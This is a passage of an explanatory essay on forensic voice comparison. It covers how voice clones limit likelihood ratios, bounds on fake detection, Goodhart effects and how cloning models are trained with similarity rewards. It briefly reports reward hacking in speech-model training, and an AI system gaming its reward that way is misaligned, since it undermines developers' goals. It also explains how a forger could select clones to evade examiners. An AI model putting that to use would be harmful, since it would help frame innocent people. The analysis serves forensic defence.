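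The researchers tested the system on a database of 233 Australian women who had each attended at least two recording sessions, a week or more apart. They randomly assigned 125 of the women to train the part of the system that compares embeddings, and kept 108 for calibration and testing with cross-validation. Each woman's first session represented a disputed call, and her later sessions represented the known recordings. Because the original recordings were high quality, the researchers passed them through simulations of the mobile network, the landline and the call centers' compression. For each format and duration, this gave 108 same-speaker comparisons and 11,556 different-speaker comparisons.

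The researchers had already run the same tests on 78 men. This gave them a chance to modify the system before testing it on the women if it did badly, though they ended up changing nothing. Tuning it to the women's recordings would have made the final results look too good. The table gives the range of Cllr across the three compression formats.

| Speech in the disputed call | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
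| 5 seconds | 0.37–0.46 | 0.33–0.38 |
| 20 seconds | 0.18–0.21 | 0.10–0.14 |
| 60 seconds | 0.11–0.12 | 0.07–0.09 |
| 180 seconds | 0.07–0.10 | 0.06–0.08 |

Even five seconds of speech was informative, and more than about 90 seconds added little. Weber and colleagues could not tell why the system did worse on women. The larger set of women may have included more similar voices, the system may have learned men's voices better, or women's voices may be harder to tell apart. In one of the three formats, the Tippett plots for women's speech supported LRs in the hundreds with five seconds of speech. With 30 seconds or more, they supported LRs in the thousands for the same speaker and in the tens of thousands for different speakers.

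The researchers also tested the software on an older benchmark that reflects a noisier case, with a 46-second landline call and an interview in an echoing room. Its Cllr there was 0.208, equal to the best published result, compared with 0.06 to 0.12 for 45 seconds of men's speech under the call-center conditions. Because the same software's Cllr varies with the recording conditions, the landlord's examiner could not use the table's 20-second row for a shouted voicemail.

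### Validating a human examiner

Software can run 11,556 comparisons without supervision, but a human examiner cannot. In the United Kingdom, most voice evidence comes from analysts who listen, take acoustic measurements and form an opinion. Kirchhübel, Brown and Foulkes (2023) argue in *What does method validation look like for forensic voice comparison* that such a method cannot be separated from the analyst who uses it, and they propose testing the analyst rather than validating each feature of the voice separately. Even a measurement of average pitch depends on which stretches of speech the analyst selects and how they set up the software. Validating each feature for every accent and recording condition would be a huge task, and the results would not show whether the analyst combines the features sensibly.

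Their example was a mock case, with Kirchhübel as the analyst. Brown picked nine pairs of recordings from a collection that Kirchhübel had not worked with, and a panel of three, including Brown, chose the most suitable pair. One recording was a call to the police and the other was a conversation with a car dealership, and each contained about a minute of speech. Kirchhübel wrote a report as if for a real case. Foulkes then analyzed the same recordings before reading the report, though he used the sound files that Kirchhübel had edited. Kirchhübel found "moderately strong support" for a single speaker and Foulkes found "moderate support". Both were right, and their detailed observations were very similar.

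Morrison responded in *A single test pair does not a method validation make* (2023), which Kirchhübel, Brown and Foulkes quote and answer in *Realistic solutions for practising forensic scientists*. He suggested that a practical validation set might include from the upper tens to the lower hundreds of speakers. If that was unworkable for human analysis, he said, examiners should switch to software under human supervision. He also doubted that the two analysts had followed the likelihood-ratio framework, because they used a verbal scale that stands for numerical ranges without assigning any numbers.

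The three reply that one comparison takes an analyst at least ten hours, so 100 same-speaker and 100 different-speaker tests would take 2,000 hours, or about 50 working weeks. Analysts might have to repeat all the tests for different recording conditions. By their count, the field in the United Kingdom consisted of about five people working alone and one company with four analysts. Many recordings are also too poor for software, so a software-only rule would leave many cases without analysis. English law adds a further difficulty. In *R v Slade* (2015), the Court of Appeal declined to admit evidence from automatic speaker recognition but did not rule it out in general. In *R v Atkins and Atkins* (2009), it discouraged experts from attaching numbers to opinions that are not based on a database.

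They also say that Morrison misrepresented their proposal. They meant the mock case as one item in a portfolio that an analyst would build over a career, with different accents, recording conditions and exercises such as blind grouping.

This is a fair correction, and the review of Kirchhübel's reasoning gives information that a count of right answers would not. But a coin toss would also get one pair right half the time. An analyst would need 59 correct answers in a row to rule out a 5% error rate at the usual 95% confidence level. At ten hours per pair, that is about 15 working weeks. An analyst could build a portfolio of that size over several years, provided it counted every result, including the failures. However, the pairs would come from a mixture of conditions, so the error rate might not apply to a particular case.

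An error rate would also not show what likelihood ratio (LR) "moderately strong support" corresponds to. Such phrases may overstate the evidence. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* describes a pair of photographs for which most examiners chose "strong support" that they showed the same person. The calculated LR was about 27, whereas ENFSI's scale ties that phrase to an LR of at least 10,000. Voice examiners may be more careful, but there is no way to know without comparable test results. In a 2025 commentary, Morrison discusses proposals to train a statistical model on examiners' answers in large tests and use it to convert their verbal conclusions into LRs. This would calibrate the examiners' conclusions, but it needs many test comparisons, which British voice examiners say they lack the resources to do.

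Morrison's preferred alternative is better supported by evidence where it can be used. *Statistical Models in Forensic Voice Comparison* (Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues, 2020) cites several studies in which automatic systems performed much better than methods using acoustic measurements such as formants. Those studies do not show how an experienced listener compares with software on a recording like the landlord's voicemail.

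### Current standards

The interpretation part of ISO's *Forensic sciences* (2025), the international standard, covers both human judgment and statistical models without favoring either. Methods "shall be suitable" for their intended use and "should be supported by relevant validation studies". In ISO documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so this clause does not require examiners to run a validation like the one for the call-center case. In *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences*, Morrison, Elliot and colleagues (2025) offer a stricter way to follow the standard, using methods that examiners have calibrated and validated under casework conditions. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, has published a general framework for forensic validation that builds on the ISO standard but leaves the details to each discipline.

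England and Wales have a statutory code for forensic work, but its current version does not cover voice comparison. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2025), in force since October 2, 2025, lists speech and audio analysis among the activities to which the code "does not yet apply". The code does apply to experts who compare handwriting for criminal courts. An appendix to the Regulator's older *Codes of Practice and Conduct* required accreditation for speech and audio testing, but it is now obsolete. Judges can still ask about validation, because court rules let them consider the validity of an expert's methods.

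### Two kinds of test pair

Morrison and colleagues describe only two kinds of validation pair, same-speaker and different-speaker. A recording of the tenant paired with a clone of his voice is neither, because no person spoke the words in the clone. Clones therefore do not contribute to either average in Cllr or to either curve in a Tippett plot. Software could have an excellent Cllr of 0.1 and still give every competent clone an LR of 5,000 in favor of the person it imitates. Its validation report would be the same if it rejected every clone.

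Human mimics would count as different speakers, but ordinary speech databases do not include them, so a high LR between two speakers reflects an accidental resemblance. The different-speaker curve measures how often such accidents happen in the relevant population, not how often someone would succeed after listening to the tenant's videos and practicing, or after generating fifty clones and keeping the best one. The consensus includes deliberate disguise among the conditions that can affect a recording, so an examiner who suspected a mimic could in principle recruit mimics for the test.

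Human competency tests have the same gap if they follow the mock case, for which Brown wanted a pair of recordings known to come from either one speaker or two. The statutory *Code of Practice* (2025) for England and Wales similarly lists the analysis of a recording's authenticity separately from speaker comparison.

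## What an optimizing forger does to a likelihood ratio

The ordinary likelihood ratio (LR) for the landlord's voicemail compares the tenant with other men but leaves out voice clones. Including them adds one term to the denominator. That term limits how large the LR can be, however well the software tells people apart, and it can even make a very close resemblance evidence that the tenant did not speak.

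### A score of 0.65

The calculation needs similarity scores from genuine speech. For *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, a study of how to make a cloning model forget particular voices, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) drew 100 same-speaker pairs and 100 different-speaker pairs from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. They scored each pair with a speaker-embedding network. The same-speaker scores averaged 0.66, with the middle half between 0.57 and 0.76. The different-speaker scores averaged 0.09, with the middle half between 0.02 and 0.17.

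Suppose both sets of scores follow a normal distribution. The quartiles of a normal distribution are about 1.35 standard deviations apart, so the standard deviations are 0.19 / 1.35 = 0.141 for the same speaker and 0.15 / 1.35 = 0.111 for different speakers. If the voicemail and the interview score 0.65, the height of the curve at that score is 2.82 for the same speaker and 0.0000107 for different speakers. The LR is 2.82 / 0.0000107, or about 260,000.

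That figure is too unreliable to use in court. A score of 0.65 is five standard deviations above the different-speaker mean. On a bell curve, about one different-speaker pair in 4 million would score that high, but Kim and colleagues measured only 100 pairs. Real scores could easily have a thicker tail, since brothers and men from the same town may sound more alike than the curve predicts. Morrison and colleagues would call such an LR suspicious, because it is far beyond what 100 test pairs could support. The recordings are also calm readings, and the score does not account for typicality. But an overwhelming result is a useful starting point, because it lets us see how much of the evidence remains once the calculation includes clones.

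### The ceiling

Now suppose that clones of the tenant's voice score 0.60 on average against his genuine speech, with a standard deviation of 0.10. This assumed average is lower than those measured for VoiceBox, the cloning model that Kim and colleagues started from. VoiceBox averaged 0.649 when it imitated people it had never been trained on and 0.708 for ten people whose speech was in its training data. Genuine pairs averaged 0.66.

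At a score of 0.65, the clone curve's height is 3.52, so the LR for the tenant against a clone is 2.82 / 3.52, or 0.80. The score is slightly more probable if a machine produced the voicemail than if the tenant did, but an LR this close to 1 gives the court almost no help in deciding which one did.

The court, however, has to decide whether the tenant made the call, and if he did not, the voice could belong either to another man or to a clone. Let *c* be the clone share, the probability that the voicemail is a clone if the tenant did not leave it. The denominator of the LR is then a weighted average:

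LR = p(score | tenant) / [(1 − c) × p(score | other man) + c × p(score | clone)]

Dividing the top and bottom by p(score | tenant) gives an equivalent formula in terms of the two separate LRs:

LR = 1 / [(1 − c) / LR(man) + c / LR(clone)]

With a clone share of 1%, the first term in the brackets is 0.99 / 260,000, or about 0.000004, and the second is 0.01 / 0.80, or 0.0125. The second is more than 3,000 times as large, so it almost entirely determines the LR, which is 80.

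Better voice comparison reduces only the first term, which can never go below zero. The LR therefore cannot exceed the value it would have if that term vanished:

LR ≤ LR(clone) / c

The ceiling here is also 80 (0.80 / 0.01). If engineers made the software a hundred times better at ruling out other men, raising LR(man) from 260,000 to 26 million, the combined LR would rise from 80.1 to 80.2. To reach 1,000 at the same clone share, the examiner would need evidence at least ten times as probable from the tenant as from a clone. A different embedding network might provide it, but only if it responded to something the cloning program got wrong.

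| Clone share | LR at a score of 0.65 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260,000 | none |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 62,000 | 80,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7,800 | 8,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 800 | 800 |
| 1 in 100 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 in 10 | 8 | 8 |

A clone share of about three in a million would halve the original LR. So small a share could be ignored if the evidence were weak. If the LR against other men were 5, even a 1% clone share would lower it only to about 4.7. The largest LRs lose the most because they depend on the alternative explanations being extremely improbable.

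The result does not depend much on the doubtful tail. If the different-speaker curve were a thousand times higher at 0.65, LR(man) would be about 260 and the combined LR about 62. The algebra is also the same if the evidence is a set of formant measurements instead of the cosine, or a score that takes typicality into account, as long as the clone reproduces that evidence.

An LR of 80 is still fairly strong evidence, but nearly all of it is evidence against other men. Suppose the court starts with a probability of 50% for the tenant, 49.5% for another man and 0.5% for a clone. After a score of 0.65, the probabilities become 98.8%, 0.0004% and 1.2%. The comparison has practically ruled out the other man, but it has lowered the odds of the tenant against a clone from 100 to 1 to 80 to 1.

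A score of 0.20 gives an LR of about 1/160 for the tenant being the speaker, and a 1% clone share barely changes it, because a competent clone, like the tenant, would seldom score so low. The possibility of cloning therefore weakens voice evidence that incriminates a suspect but hardly affects voice evidence that clears him.

### Who should set the clone share

An examiner could include clones when defining the alternative proposition. Examiners already choose the relevant population, which according to Morrison and colleagues can be a large group, a small group or one other person. Adding that one in a hundred of the alternatives is a machine may seem a small step.

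An examiner can collect recordings of men with the right accent and measure their voices, but has no comparable data on how often somebody frames a plumbing contractor during a lawsuit. The clone share depends on who knew about the dispute, whether the landlord or anyone else stood to gain, what is in the phone records and how easily a stranger could find the videos. The court will hear about all of these from other witnesses, so it should set the clone share for the same reason it sets the prior odds.

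It is better for the examiner to report two LRs, one for the tenant against another man and one for the tenant against a clone. The court can then weigh the three explanations using whatever clone share it finds reasonable, and the examiner can supply a table like the one above to show how the result changes with that share. A judge may find it hard to say whether the share is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand, but a court that accepts the ordinary LR as an answer to the whole question is assuming that the share is zero.

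To calculate the second LR, an examiner needs to test clones made with programs the forger could plausibly have used and put through the same telephone channel as the voicemail. Without such tests, the examiner can still report the first LR, provided they tell the court plainly that it is not evidence for or against cloning.

### When a resemblance is too close

So far, the clones have been slightly less similar to the tenant than his own recordings are. A forger who works to raise the score may overshoot and make clones that are more similar. Suppose these clones have a mean score of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the voicemail scores 0.80. At 0.80, the height of the same-speaker curve is 1.73, because recordings of one person from different occasions do not often score that high, and the height of the clone curve is 4.84. The LR is 1.73 / 4.84, or 0.36, so the score is almost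 three times as probable if the voicemail is a clone.

| Score | LR against other men | LR against ordinary clones | LR against over-optimized clones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 3,100 | 0.59 | 780 |
| 0.65 | 260,000 | 0.80 | 2.6 |
| 0.75 | 31 million | 1.8 | 0.29 |
| 0.80 | 370 million | 3.2 | 0.36 |

The figures against other men are right to rise with the score, since a higher score is stronger evidence against a stranger, but they are absurd as measurements for the reasons already given. Against over-optimized clones, the LR falls from 780 to 0.29 as the score rises from 0.55 to 0.75. If 1% of the alternatives were clones of this kind, a score of 0.65 would give a combined LR of about 260 and a score of 0.80 would give about 36. An examiner who knew only about strangers would report the score of 0.80 as more than a thousand times stronger evidence than the score of 0.65.

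An examiner has to know roughly what scores forgers produce before treating a high score as a warning. At 0.90, the LR against over-optimized clones rises back to 7.5, because clones with a mean score of 0.75 rarely score that high. A forger who aimed higher would shift the range of scores that suggest forgery. The bell curves are also particularly unreliable at scores as far from their centers as 0.90.

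A forger doesn't need much skill to reach a mean of 0.75. Suppose the forger generates ten ordinary clones, with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.10, scores each against the tenant's genuine speech and keeps the best. The best of ten independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best clone's score would have a mean of 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.06. The best of fifty would average about 0.82. This assumes that the forger can compute the examiner's score or a close substitute, and that repeated attempts at one voice vary as much as the assumed curve. If they vary less, each extra attempt helps less.

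Some evidence suggests that clones can resemble a sample more than the speaker's other recordings do. Kim and colleagues asked 25 listeners to rate the similarity of pairs of recordings from 1 to 5. For speakers whom the model had not been trained on, VoiceBox clones averaged 4.47 and other genuine recordings of the same person averaged 3.70. Part of the gap arose because the researchers told listeners to consider speaking style, room acoustics and background noise as well as the voice. A clone can copy all of these from its three-second sample, but some of them usually change when a person speaks again on another day. The warning sign is therefore most useful when the examiner can compare the voicemail with several known recordings. If the voicemail resembles one plumbing video much more closely than the tenant's other recordings do, somebody may have cloned the voice from that video.

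Signature examiners have dealt with this problem for a long time. The alternative to a genuine signature is usually an imitation, rather than a stranger's coincidentally similar writing, so the denominator of the likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence given a forger. Voice comparison has only recently adopted this approach. Resemblance in overall shape is weak evidence against a skilled imitator, so examiners also look for signs of slow or hesitant drawing, which are hard to avoid when copying another person's pen strokes.

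The 1860s court fight over Sylvia Ann Howland's will was partly about whether a signature matched a genuine one too closely. Howland's niece relied on an addendum to the will. According to the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, the executor's experts testified that the signature on the addendum was identical to the accepted signature on the will. They said nobody could repeat a signature so exactly and concluded that someone had traced it. Benjamin Peirce, a Harvard mathematician who testified, compared 30 downstrokes in the two signatures and calculated that agreement in all 30 was extremely improbable if both were genuine.

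Peirce's figure exaggerated the evidence because he treated the 30 strokes as independent, like coin tosses, when a person who signs in a hurry or in a cramped space changes many strokes at once. He was still right about the direction of the evidence, because perfect agreement is rare between two genuine signatures and common between a signature and its tracing. Perfect agreement therefore gives an LR below 1 for genuineness, as a score of 0.80 does against over-optimized clones.

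In 1879 the Superior Court of New York City used the same reasoning, without the arithmetic, on two disputed signatures that coincided with a third, on a receipt, when held up to the light. A genuine signature on another document was about a quarter of an inch shorter. The court concluded that the forger had traced the disputed signatures from the receipt, or that the signature on the receipt was itself traced from something else. A close match can therefore show that two items have a common source without showing that either is genuine. Likewise, if someone had slipped a voice clone in among the tenant's known recordings, a cloned voicemail would match it very well.

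### What the forger needs

The ceiling applies even if the forger has only a recording of the tenant, which the tenant's videos provide, and a program that produces a good clone. The forger does not need the police interview or the examiner's software, and need not expect an examiner to hear the voicemail. VoiceBox was trained to fill gaps in recordings, with no similarity score as a target, and its clones still scored about as high as genuine speech.

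The quality of the clone matters much more than the forger's intent. If clones of the tenant averaged only 0.30, with the same standard deviation of 0.10, the LR against a clone at a score of 0.65 would be about 320. With a clone share of 1%, the combined LR would be about 29,000, and the court could fairly ignore the difference between that and 260,000. A poor clone therefore leaves the comparison nearly as useful as before. So would a good clone degraded by a telephone line, provided the line did not degrade the tenant's own voice equally.

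To raise the score on purpose, the forger has to generate several versions of the clone or adjust the program, and needs a way to measure progress. The forger can do this without the examiner's network. Networks trained to tell speakers apart often respond to similar properties of speech, so a clone chosen with one may also score well on another. But some of the gain will reflect quirks of the forger's network and will not carry over. The more the two networks' scores disagree, the less the forger's extra effort will raise the examiner's score.

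A forger who knows about over-similarity can avoid it by keeping a clone that scores near 0.66 and discarding one that scores 0.85. If the forger does this perfectly, the clones' scores follow the same curve as those of the tenant's genuine recordings. The LR against a clone is then 1 at every score, and with a clone share of 1% the combined LR can never exceed 100. The forger cannot push the LR against a clone below 1 at every score, because each curve covers a total probability of 1. If clones are more common than genuine recordings at some scores, they must be less common at others.

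A warning based on excessive similarity therefore works only against forgers who make their samples too similar to the genuine ones. It is still useful because many forgers will do this, but an ordinary score gives an examiner no evidence about whether the sample came from a forger who aimed for such a score.

### How much any detector can achieve

The same limit applies to methods more elaborate than a similarity score. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) derives it for detectors of machine-written text, but the proof covers any two probability distributions. One of the paper's examples is a model trained to imitate a particular person's writing.

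They use the total variation distance (TV), which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If genuine recordings score below 0.7 in 60% of cases and clones do so in 80%, the distance is at least 0.2. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. Detector performance is measured here by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine item. A coin toss achieves 0.5 and a perfect detector achieves 1. The bound is:

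AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a distance of 0.2, even the best possible detector has an AUROC below 0.7. The distance between the same-speaker scores and the scores of the ordinary clones above is about 0.24, so no rule that uses only the score can exceed an AUROC of 0.71. The distance between same-speaker and different-speaker scores is about 0.98, which is why the software is so good at telling speakers apart, the task engineers built it for.

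A related bound, more relevant to a court, is that the share of fakes a detector catches cannot exceed its false alarm rate plus TV. A rule based on the score that flags no more than 1% of genuine recordings as clones could catch at most about 25% of the clones. Catching 90% at that false alarm rate would require a TV of at least 0.89.

These limits apply to whatever information the detector uses. The similarity score reduces a whole recording to one number, so two recordings with the same score can still differ in many ways. The distance between genuine and cloned recordings may therefore be much larger than the distance between their scores. The proof rules out extracting more from the score with a cleverer threshold, but it gives no reason to abandon a test that examines the rest of the signal.

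Sadasivan and colleagues also argue that the distance will shrink as imitators improve. This is plausible, and in their experiments the estimated distance from human text fell as language models grew from the smallest version of GPT-2 to the largest. But they could calculate the exact distance only for artificial three-symbol sequences. For real text, they had to sort the vocabulary into five groups and compare sequences of group labels, which discards most of the detail a detector might use. Unlike the bound, which is a theorem, the forecast is therefore an extrapolation from fairly crude estimates on old models.

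Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but dispute the pessimistic conclusion drawn from it. A detector may have many samples from one source, such as all the posts of a social media account. If the samples are independent and the two distributions differ at all, the total variation distance between sets of samples approaches 1 as the sets grow. The number of samples required is roughly proportional to 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single sample, so halving TV quadruples the number required.

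In one experiment, giving a simple detector two passages instead of one raised its AUROC from 73% to 97%. If the detector's scores followed bell curves of equal width, a second, independent passage of the same quality would raise it to only about 81%, so rearranging the data in pairs probably made the task easier in some other way.

The reply is sound, but it is little help to the landlord, who has only one voicemail. An examiner could cut it into ten two-second pieces, but they would share a mood, a telephone line and, if the voicemail is a clone, a single run of the program. Chakraborty and colleagues show that dependent samples add less information than independent ones. Ten separate messages would help more. Under the assumed curves, ten independent messages from the tenant would typically give a combined LR of about 27 against clones, and ten clones would typically give about 1/6. These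 figures are optimistic, because every message would be compared with the same interview, and anything unusual about it would affect all ten scores.

### Goodhart effects

This problem is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a statistical relationship to break down once people start using it to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimization, of the relationship between a goal and its proxy. The examiner's goal is to find out whether the tenant spoke, and the proxy is resemblance to genuine samples.

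"Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" distinguishes four ways a proxy can fail when it is used to pursue a goal. In the regressional kind, choosing the item with the highest proxy score also selects for error in the proxy, so the chosen item is usually worse than it looks. In the extremal kind, the proxy reaches values at which its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds, such as a score far beyond those in the validation data. In the causal kind, somebody changes the proxy without changing the goal, as when a teacher raises students' grades without teaching them anything. In the adversarial kind, another party with different aims can deliberately cause any of these effects.

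A voice clone is adversarial, and it works mostly by the causal route. The forger increases the resemblance without the shared speaker that resemblance normally indicates. A later paper, *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018), lists spoofing, or feeding false inputs to a system, among the ways one party can defeat another's measurements.

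Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model of the adversarial case also explains why the clone share may be higher than it first appears. The regulator's metric is the sum of the goal and another factor, X. Across all cases, X may be unrelated to what the adversary wants. But when the regulator selects cases with high values of the metric, it also selects for high values of X, and an adversary who has prepared for this will be concentrated among the selected cases.

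Voice cases go through such a selection before they reach an examiner. The police asked for a comparison because the landlord or an officer thought that the voicemail sounded like the tenant. Suppose that, of the threatening messages that a suspect did not leave, one in 1,000 is a clone of his voice, and that every clone sounds enough like him to prompt a comparison but only 2% of other callers do. Clones then make up 1 / (1 + 999 × 0.02), or almost 5%, of the messages that reach the laboratory and that the suspect did not leave. The ceiling at a score of 0.65 drops from 800 to about 17. These rates are invented, but the ceiling will drop whenever clones are more likely than other callers to prompt a comparison. Morrison and Enzinger allowed for this selection among human speakers in their call-center case by limiting the population to men who sounded enough like the caller to arouse suspicion.

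El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the form depends on the tails of the discrepancy between measure and goal, and that long tails favor the strong form. They study the optimization of a single measure rather than a court weighing explanations, but a similar division applies here. A score of 0.65 gives the court almost no evidence against ordinary clones. With over-optimized clones, raising the score to 0.80 makes the tenant's involvement less probable, and where that change occurs depends on the assumed shape of the curves.

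### The Mayfield fingerprint

Resemblance can also mislead when nobody has forged anything. On March 11, 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and asked other countries to help identify it. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (US Department of Justice, Office of the Inspector General, 2006) describes how the FBI ran a computer search of millions of prints and obtained 20 candidates. An examiner compared them with the Madrid print and identified Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner verified the identification and a unit chief agreed.

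The FBI arrested Mayfield in May. ABC News' *FBI Problems Led to Wrongful Terror Arrest* reported that a court-appointed expert also identified the fingerprint as his. The Spanish police, who had doubted the match since April, then identified an Algerian man as the source. The FBI withdrew its identification and released Mayfield after 14 days. It formally apologized to him and his family, according to a follow-up report by the DOJ Office of the Inspector General.

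The DOJ Office of the Inspector General put the unusual similarity of the two prints first among the causes of the error. Examiners compounded the problem by letting Mayfield's print influence how they read the blurred Madrid print, relying on extremely small details and explaining away differences. They did not initially suspect Mayfield himself. The first examiner told the Inspector General that he knew only an FBI number and which finger the print came from, and the computer's list of candidates contained no names.

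The FBI's *Statement on Brandon Mayfield Case* first blamed the error on an image of substandard quality and a "remarkable number of points of similarity" between the prints. The Inspector General later concluded that image quality had not contributed. The FBI and the Inspector General agreed on the similarity, which the database search explains. A computer that searches millions of prints for the closest ones will return close ones, whether or not the right person is in the database. Forensic Resources, a website for defense lawyers, highlights the Inspector General's warning that a database of this size can produce a "confusingly similar" candidate.

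The voice scores show how strong this effect can be. If the police compared the voicemail with recordings of a million innocent men, and the scores followed the different-speaker curve, the highest would typically be about 0.63, close to the average for genuine pairs. That score would give an LR of about 100,000 for that man against a randomly chosen one. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is regressional. Picking the highest score selects for both a shared source and coincidental similarity, so if the speaker isn't among the men compared, the top match is coincidental.

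A search can be corrected for in the prior odds, whereas a forgery requires a change to the LR itself. The match between the voicemail and the best of a million men is as improbable as the LR implies for any one man chosen in advance, so the LR is correct, but it still has to be combined with the prior odds. If any of ten million men could have made the call, and the police have searched one million of them, an LR of 100,000 leaves the best candidate with a probability of only about 1%. A court that knows the size of the search can allow for it. The prior odds against other men do not correct for a clone, because the LR leaves out the possibility that the voice was cloned.

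Verification offers limited protection in either situation. The second examiner, the unit chief and the court's expert all looked at the same two prints, so the resemblance that misled the first examiner could mislead them too. Three examiners who heard the same good voice clone could be misled in much the same way.

Search-selected prints misled examiners in the Mayfield case, but the evidence on how often this happens is mixed. Forensic Resources' *Fingerprint Error Rate on Close Non-Matches* (2020) reports research by Jonathan Koehler and Siquan Liu on a mandatory proficiency test that included two very similar pairs of prints from different people. The false identification rates on those pairs were 15.9% and 28.1%. In a larger experiment, *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), 156 examiners compared prints with candidates from searches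 of the FBI's newer, larger database. They wrongly identified only 0.2% of the non-matching pairs as matches. One participant made most of those errors, and no two examiners made the same error. The researchers found no sign that the larger database had increased the error rate.

The results are compatible because Koehler and Liu studied two exceptionally difficult pairs, while the larger experiment covered many search results, most of which were presumably easier. Its examiners also declined to decide in a substantial minority of cases. Together, the studies suggest that trained examiners reject the great majority of misleading candidates but can still be fooled by the few closest ones. Laboratories can measure that risk because the prints in a database do not change in response to the examiners' methods, but a measured error rate for voice clones can go out of date as soon as forgers have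 a better program.

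## How voice-cloning systems are trained to score as similar

Voice-cloning programs are improving mainly because developers want better products. *SwanVoice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the Chinese company ByteDance for podcasts and short dramas, which can speak in up to four voices. One error its developers set out to fix was that a voice could drift away from the user's sample. A speaker-recognition network measures how closely the voice matches the sample and gives a single number, the similarity score, which developers can train a model to raise.

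Such training optimizes for similarity as a forger would, although the people who run it do not intend to deceive anyone. A forger who wants to frame the landlord's tenant may not need to generate fifty clones and keep the best, because the developers have already trained the program to produce clones that score well.

### Gradients from a speaker-recognition network

The most direct method is to include dissimilarity in the loss, the number that training reduces. Li, Kumar and Jin (2024), in *DMOSpeech*, used a speaker-verification loss:

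loss = 1 − cosine(embedding of the genuine sample, embedding of the clone)

A clone that scores 0.55 has a loss of 0.45, and one that scores 0.69 has a loss of 0.31. A speaker-recognition network is a long chain of arithmetic, so software can work backward from the loss, through the network, to every adjustable number in the voice generator and calculate which small change to each would reduce the loss. These results are called gradients. Training applies the changes to the generator, leaves the speaker-recognition network unchanged, and repeats the process many thousands of times.

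An earlier model, YourTTS, used a similar loss in 2022 with little benefit. DMOSpeech attributes this to parts of the program that gradients could not pass through. DMOSpeech's original model was a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in stages. It took 128 steps, too many to work backward through, and the early steps contained no intelligible speech to score. DMOSpeech therefore trained a second model to do the job in four steps and switched on the speaker-verification loss after that model's first 10,000 rounds of training.

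The loss raised the average similarity score of the four-step model's clones from 0.53 to 0.70. But the word error rate, the share of words that speech-recognition software gets wrong, also rose, from 5.7% to 6.6%, and listeners' ratings of naturalness fell from 4.19 to 4.07 out of 5. The final model had a second loss for speaking the right words, which made both measures better than they were without the first loss. It had a word error rate of 1.9% and a naturalness rating of 4.27, with a similarity score of 0.69.

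When the researchers generated the same sentence 50 times from the same sample, the four-step model's speech also varied less in pitch than the original model's. In the two examples they plot, its pitch centered on the sample's average. If clones vary less than a real speaker does, a very high similarity score could be a warning sign. However, this narrowing was in pitch rather than in similarity scores, and it came from the reduction to four steps, not from the speaker-verification loss.

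### Similarity as a reward

To calculate gradients, developers need access to the inside of the speaker-recognition network. With reinforcement learning, they need only its scores. The model generates several versions of a sentence, software scores each one, and training makes the model more likely to produce versions like the high-scoring ones. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which speech researchers borrowed from the training of language models. It rates each version against the others in its group:

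advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If four versions score 0.52, 0.56, 0.60 and 0.64, the average is 0.58 and the standard deviation is 0.045, so their advantages are −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. Training makes the last two versions more probable and the first two less probable. GRPO changes the model itself, so the model's next clones will tend to score higher, whereas a forger who just keeps the best of ten clones gets one good recording.

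Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Targets*, applied GRPO to cases where only one short recording of the target is available, as many forgers would find. They adapted an existing model, LLaSA-1B, separately to each speaker, using one recording and its transcript. In each round, the model generated eight versions of each of four new sentences, and the reward was the cosine similarity between each version and the genuine recording. The researchers did not need recordings of the target saying those sentences.

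Average similarity rose from 0.574 to 0.647, and the word error rate fell from 3.7% to 3.0%. Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the one recording, instead lowered similarity to 0.536 and raised the word error rate to 18.2%, largely because the model learned to stop as soon as the recording ended and often produced near-silence.

Listeners still rated the GRPO clones as less natural than genuine recordings, at 3.87 out of 5 compared with 4.38. The model had scored 3.83 before the training, a difference well within the margin of error. This is unsurprising, since the reward measured only the voice. Park and colleagues did not ask listeners whether the clones sounded more like the target after the training.

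Training can also raise similarity without using a similarity score. In self-distillation, one copy of the model receives the genuine recording as a prompt and guides another copy that receives only the text. This raised similarity to 0.609 with no change in the word error rate, and each training step took about an eighth of the time. Banning speaker-recognition scores as training targets would therefore not prevent developers from making clones more similar.

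### Other reward designs

If developers reward only one measure, the model may improve on it while getting worse on everything else, which is known as reward hacking. Wang, Tian and colleagues at Alibaba report in *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026) that this often happened in their work. They therefore rewarded a combination of similarity, the accuracy of an automatic transcript, and an automatic estimate of sound quality. They first divided each reward by its standard deviation, because similarity varied less than sound quality and would otherwise have had less influence than its weight suggested. When they increased the weight on sound quality, similarity improved more slowly.

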